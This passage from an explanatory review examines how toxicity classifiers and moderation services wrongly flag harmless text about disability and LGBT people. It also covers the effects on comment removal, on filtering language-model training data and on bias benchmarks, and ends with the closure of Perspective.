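With automatic removal, a shift of 0.007 adds about two wrong removals per 1,000 harmless comments to the 15 that would happen anyway. A shift of 0.057 nearly doubles the number of wrong removals. Small effects also add up when many sites share a service. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If one in a thousand of those requests had been a harmless comment about deafness, two extra removals per 1,000 would have meant about 1,000 a day.

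The number of removals also depends on how the shift is spread across comments. If the average rise of 0.007 came from a rise of 0.35 in 20 of the scores, about four extra comments would cross the cut-off instead of two.

A review queue orders comments by score and has no cut-off, so a small shift can affect any comment in it. Because most harmless comments have very low scores, a slight rise moves one of them past many others. On a site that holds comments until a moderator approves them, that comment is published later if moderators start with the lowest scores, or sooner if they start with the highest. On a site that publishes comments first and then checks the 50 highest scores, only the shift of 0.36 would get the example comment checked.

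Warnings also depend on a cut-off, so the same 17, 29 or 240 writers would receive one. A single warning is less serious than a removal because they can still post. But someone who often writes "I am a person with mental illness" would get a warning every time. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that this could offend people by treating the words they use for themselves as unacceptable. They did not test how many writers would reword the comment or give up.

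### An audit of five moderation services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of text, half of it toxic and half harmless, and compared the results for eight groups. The table shows their results for Civil Comments.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | AUC, women | AUC, LGBTQIA+ | AUC, disability |
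|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The two error rates cover comments on all subjects. The researchers kept only comments on which every rater agreed, so the services would probably make more mistakes on a real site. Perspective's low false positive rate may also be partly due to the choice of test, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments.

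Every service ranked comments about LGBTQIA+ people less accurately than comments about women. The researchers say the same of disability, but their Civil Comments figures support this only for Google and Microsoft. The other three services did slightly better on disability than on women. There were 1,048 comments about disability, most presumably about mental illness, so the result is weak evidence about deafness or wheelchair use. The AUCs were also calculated on comments about a group mixed with an equal number of random ones, so it is impossible to tell whether a low value reflects false positives or missed abuse.

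Hartmann and colleagues give few false positive rates for single groups. The highest is for Google, which flagged up to 99 per cent of the harmless ToxiGen statements about Jewish or disabled people. The way the researchers used Google's output may explain part of this. Google scores each text in 16 categories, including "Health" and "Religion & Belief", and the researchers took the highest score among the categories that best fitted each dataset. If "Health" was one of them, a harmless statement about disability could count as hate speech just because it was about health. The researchers were also puzzled that Google's scores showed no large bias against Muslims when they swapped words for Muslims with words for Christians. The same effect would explain this, since both kinds of sentence are about religion.

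The researchers ran this swap with 34 identity terms. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores of all five services, and the effect was largest for "gay", at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Some pairs are poor matches. For example, the researchers paired "trans" with "straight", although many trans people are straight. The test produced no usable result for disability. The researchers searched Dixon and colleagues' templates for "disabled", "disability", "disabilities" and "handicapped", but the templates contain "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed" instead. Only 31 sentences from another dataset contained a term on their list.

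### Suppression of harmless text

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) covers only harmless text that services wrongly flag. The researchers tested Perspective, the moderation services of Google and OpenAI, and two large language models acting as moderators (Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude). They used 544,000 short texts from comment collections such as Civil Comments and 24,000 longer texts, most of which were summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

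For each group they calculated a suppression ratio:

suppression = false positive rate for the group / false positive rate for all texts

If a service wrongly flags 6 per cent of harmless texts about a group and 3 per cent of all harmless texts, the ratio is 2. For services that return scores instead of decisions, the ratio is the group's median score divided by the overall median. The table gives the ratios for Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, which contain little besides the identity word.

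| Service | Ratio of | LGBT | Straight | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Median scores | 3.60 | 2.28 | 2.92 |
| Google | Median scores | 1.16 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| OpenAI | Median scores | 2.26 | 2.55 | 1.80 |
| OpenAI | False positive rates | 3.59 | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard | False positive rates | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Claude | False positive rates | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

A ratio of medians can be large even when both scores are tiny. Perspective's 3.60 could mean a rise from 0.01 to 0.036, which is too low for any site to remove a comment. OpenAI's false positive rates are more informative. According to Proebsting and colleagues, OpenAI had trained its model on sentences much like these templates. The service flagged none of the harmless sentences about disability but flagged those about LGBT people at more than three times the overall rate.

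A regression on all the harmless texts estimated the effect of each group while controlling for text length, slurs and the other groups mentioned. A text about LGBT people had about 2.0 times the odds of a false flag from Llama Guard and 1.7 times from OpenAI, with no significant difference for Claude. For texts about disability, the odds were slightly lower than for other texts with Llama Guard (0.84 times) and OpenAI (0.86 times), and slightly higher with Claude (1.06 times). Perspective and Google both gave higher scores to harmless texts about disability. The evidence of over-flagging is therefore fairly consistent for texts about LGBT people but mixed for texts about disability.

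Texts can also be wrongly flagged for reasons other than toxicity. Texts about disability were more likely than others to trigger the self-harm category, and texts about LGBT people and texts about straight people were both more likely to trigger the sexual content category. An audit of toxicity scores alone would miss a site that hid a post about living with a disability as a suicide risk.

Few of these systems are known to belong to the BERT family. Google's moderation service runs on PaLM 2, which is a large language model, as are Llama Guard and Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI do not disclose their designs. Hartmann and colleagues' appendix lists Perspective as "Multilingual BERT-based models", but this may refer to the large models that Jigsaw used to train smaller networks, rather than the networks that answered requests. The audits therefore show that the bias is not limited to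 BERT, but the error rates they report cannot be used as estimates for Toxic-BERT or any other BERT-family model.

### Evidence of harm to people

Both audits found wrong scores, but they do not show that anyone had a comment blocked or removed, because neither team had access to sites' decisions. Sites set their own cut-offs, and some send only borderline comments to a person. Jigsaw itself advised against leaving decisions entirely to Perspective.

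The closest evidence of effects on people is a study of disabled content creators by Heung and colleagues, which Hartmann and colleagues cite. It linked the wrongful removal of posts about disability to self-censorship and to creators leaving platforms. People reported these harms, but human moderators and other kinds of filter also remove posts, so a biased toxicity score is only one possible cause. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that removals would also make disability less visible to readers and so affect public attitudes, which is plausible but which nobody has measured. A platform could test the first step, wrongful removal, by publishing how often it restores removed posts after an appeal, broken down by the group they mention.

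Missed abuse also does harm, often to the same people. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services rely heavily on identity words, so they flag neutral sentences that contain one and miss hateful sentences that don't. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does.

A site's choice of service also matters. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that they often disagreed about the same content. According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more closely on sexual orientation, race and gender than on education, interests or class. The test sentences combined a mention of a group with a hateful phrase, so the results show more about how the systems detect abuse than about how they treat harmless comments.

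### Filtering the text that language models learn from

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to choose training text for language models. They score a large collection of web pages and discard those above a cut-off. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 technical reports and papers on language models and identifies eight strategies for filtering out harmful text. In their 2026 paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers had used Perspective to filter training text, and they name Google and DeepMind among the developers that did so.

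The clearest evidence about what a filter removes concerns a simpler tool, a list of forbidden words. The developers of C4, a large collection of web text, discarded every page that contained a word on such a list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 study of C4, measured how strongly removal went with 22 kinds of identity mention, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = ln [P(removed | mention) / P(removed)]

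If a filter removed 5 per cent of all pages and 20 per cent of those containing "lesbian", the PMI would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Mentions of sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the highest PMI. The researchers read a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The filter therefore removed a good deal of harmless writing about gay people, although most of the sampled text was the kind its developers wanted to exclude.

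A classifier can use context, so it may discard less harmless text than a word list does. The effect on a language model trained on the filtered text depends on how much harmless text the classifier discards and how much hostile text it keeps. Suppose there are 1,000 pages about gay people, 700 harmless and 300 hostile. A classifier that discards 20 per cent of the harmless pages and 80 per cent of the hostile ones leaves 560 and 60. The training data then contains fewer pages about gay people, but the hostile share falls from 30 to about 10 per cent. If the classifier discards only 25 per cent of the hostile pages, because most contain no slurs, 560 harmless and 225 hostile pages remain. About a fifth of the pages are lost, and the hostile share hardly changes, at about 29 per cent.

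In a position paper, Hartmann and colleagues argue that filtering training text with Perspective leaves models worse at understanding the communities whose language it over-flags. They acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. A direct test would train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare how well each understands language such as queer slang.

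### Measuring one model's bias with another

Researchers often test a language model by having it write about different groups and scoring the results with a toxicity classifier, as in 16 of the 55 papers that Hobbs reviewed. The method is circular if the classifier is itself biased against one of the groups. Let t be the true share of toxic texts about a group, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f its false positive rate for the group. The measured share is:

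m = t·r + (1 − t)·f

Suppose 5 per cent of the texts a model writes about gay men are toxic, and so are 5 per cent of those it writes about men in general. A classifier flags all the toxic texts, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless texts about gay men and 2 per cent of the harmless texts about men in general. It therefore flags 14.5 per cent of all the texts about gay men and 6.9 per cent of those about men in general, so the model appears about twice as toxic about gay men even though the true rates are equal.

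A classifier can also underestimate prejudice. If 15 per cent of a model's texts about gay men are subtly prejudiced, and the classifier catches only a quarter of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, the measured share is 5.5 per cent, which could easily make the model look fair.

The problem grows as models improve. As t approaches zero, m approaches f, and the test measures little besides the classifier's false positives. A developer can then lower m by training the model to write less about gay people.

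Comparing two models on texts about the same group is safer. If r and f are the same for both models, the difference between their measured shares is (t₁ − t₂)(r − f). The more toxic model therefore still gets the higher measured share, as long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones. Testers can also remove the identity phrase before scoring, as Hutchinson and colleagues did when they put BERT's suggested words into "A person is …". This works for single words but not for a story about a gay couple, which a person would have to read and judge.

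Training labels can introduce the same circularity. This happened when Dacon and colleagues used Toxic-BERT's labels to both train and test models. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who did the same with Perspective.

### The closure of Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are general critiques, and 83 compare Perspective with other classifiers. The remaining 140 use it as a tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training text. Any bias in its scores could therefore affect the results of more than half the papers surveyed.

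Even before the closure, measurements were hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the models without letting users choose an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in another benchmark. These results show that anyone who compared a new model's score with an older published one might have been measuring a change in Perspective.

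Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests for Perspective in February 2026 and says it will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. With these, researchers can still calculate false positive rates for a group at any cut-off, or compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The release contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so researchers cannot match scores to posts that have disappeared. The scores also come from one period of a service that kept changing, so they do not show how an earlier version would have scored the same texts.

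Saved scores are of little use for new substitution tests, which need scores for new sentences. After 31 December 2026, researchers will not be able to find out how Perspective would have scored "xe" in place of "he", or check whether "I am a deaf person" still gets 0.44. They can download Toxic-BERT and run it for as long as they keep a copy, so its results are easier to repeat. But its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, because of the labels it was trained on.

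Chance and Chang report that many sites are replacing Perspective with large language models that follow a written policy. In their tests, such models often misjudged reclaimed slurs. A site can correct a written policy without retraining the model, but changing the wording may also change the scores. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who measures toxicity with a language model publish the model's settings and full instructions, and that new projects use downloadable models with clearly numbered versions.
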